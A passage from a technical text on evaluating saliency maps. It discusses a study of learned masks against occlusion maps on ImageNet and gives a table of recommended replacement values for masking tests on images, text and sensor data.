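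Formby and colleagues used the same image-matched noise in training and testing. They replaced or restored the pixels of 500 ImageNet photographs in 50 equal steps. Their learned masks scored 16.0 per cent on deletion and 57.5 per cent on insertion, against 18.7 and 57.2 per cent for occlusion maps of the same classifier. The classifier had learned to handle the noise, so the masked images were less unfamiliar to it. But the mask generator had also trained with this noise, which may give its masks an advantage over occlusion. They report neither a random-order curve nor a standard error, so the insertion lead of 0.3 points could be chance. Testing with a second replacement value would be especially useful here.

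### Recommended choices

| Stage | Situation | Recommended choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Saliency guided training on images | Range resampling, with the dataset's range for each channel | Bright speckle reveals the mask on dark images |
| Training | Saliency guided training of an LSTM on text | Previous-word substitution, with a stated rule for the opening words | Repetition exaggerates some words |
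| Training | Saliency guided training of a transformer on text | Compare a MASK token with previous-word substitution on validation data | Neither has published evidence in its favour here |
| Training | Preparing a model for later masking tests | Random masks with the replacement that the test will use | The explanation describes the new model, not the old one |
| Testing | Images with a known background | The background value, after the same preprocessing as the images | Gaps that count as evidence go untested |
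| Testing | Synthetic time series | Fresh noise from the process that generated the data | Redundant signal keeps accuracy high |
| Testing | Photographs, convolutional network | Mean colour and interpolation, in both removal orders | Blank patches shift predictions, and interpolation can restore evidence |
| Testing | Photographs, vision transformer | Dropping patches, with mean colour as a second replacement | The remaining positions reveal the mask's shape |
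| Testing | Text, model pretrained with MASK tokens | Blocking attention and cutting words out | Cutting out can reverse the meaning |
| Testing | Text, model trained to predict the next word | Cutting words out and rewriting by a second model | The rewrite can add new evidence |
| Testing | Recorded sensor data | Matched noise and the channel's mean | A flat signal can look like a broken sensor |
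| Testing | What information the data hold | Retraining on images with interpolated pixels | Duplicate clues hide the importance of a feature |
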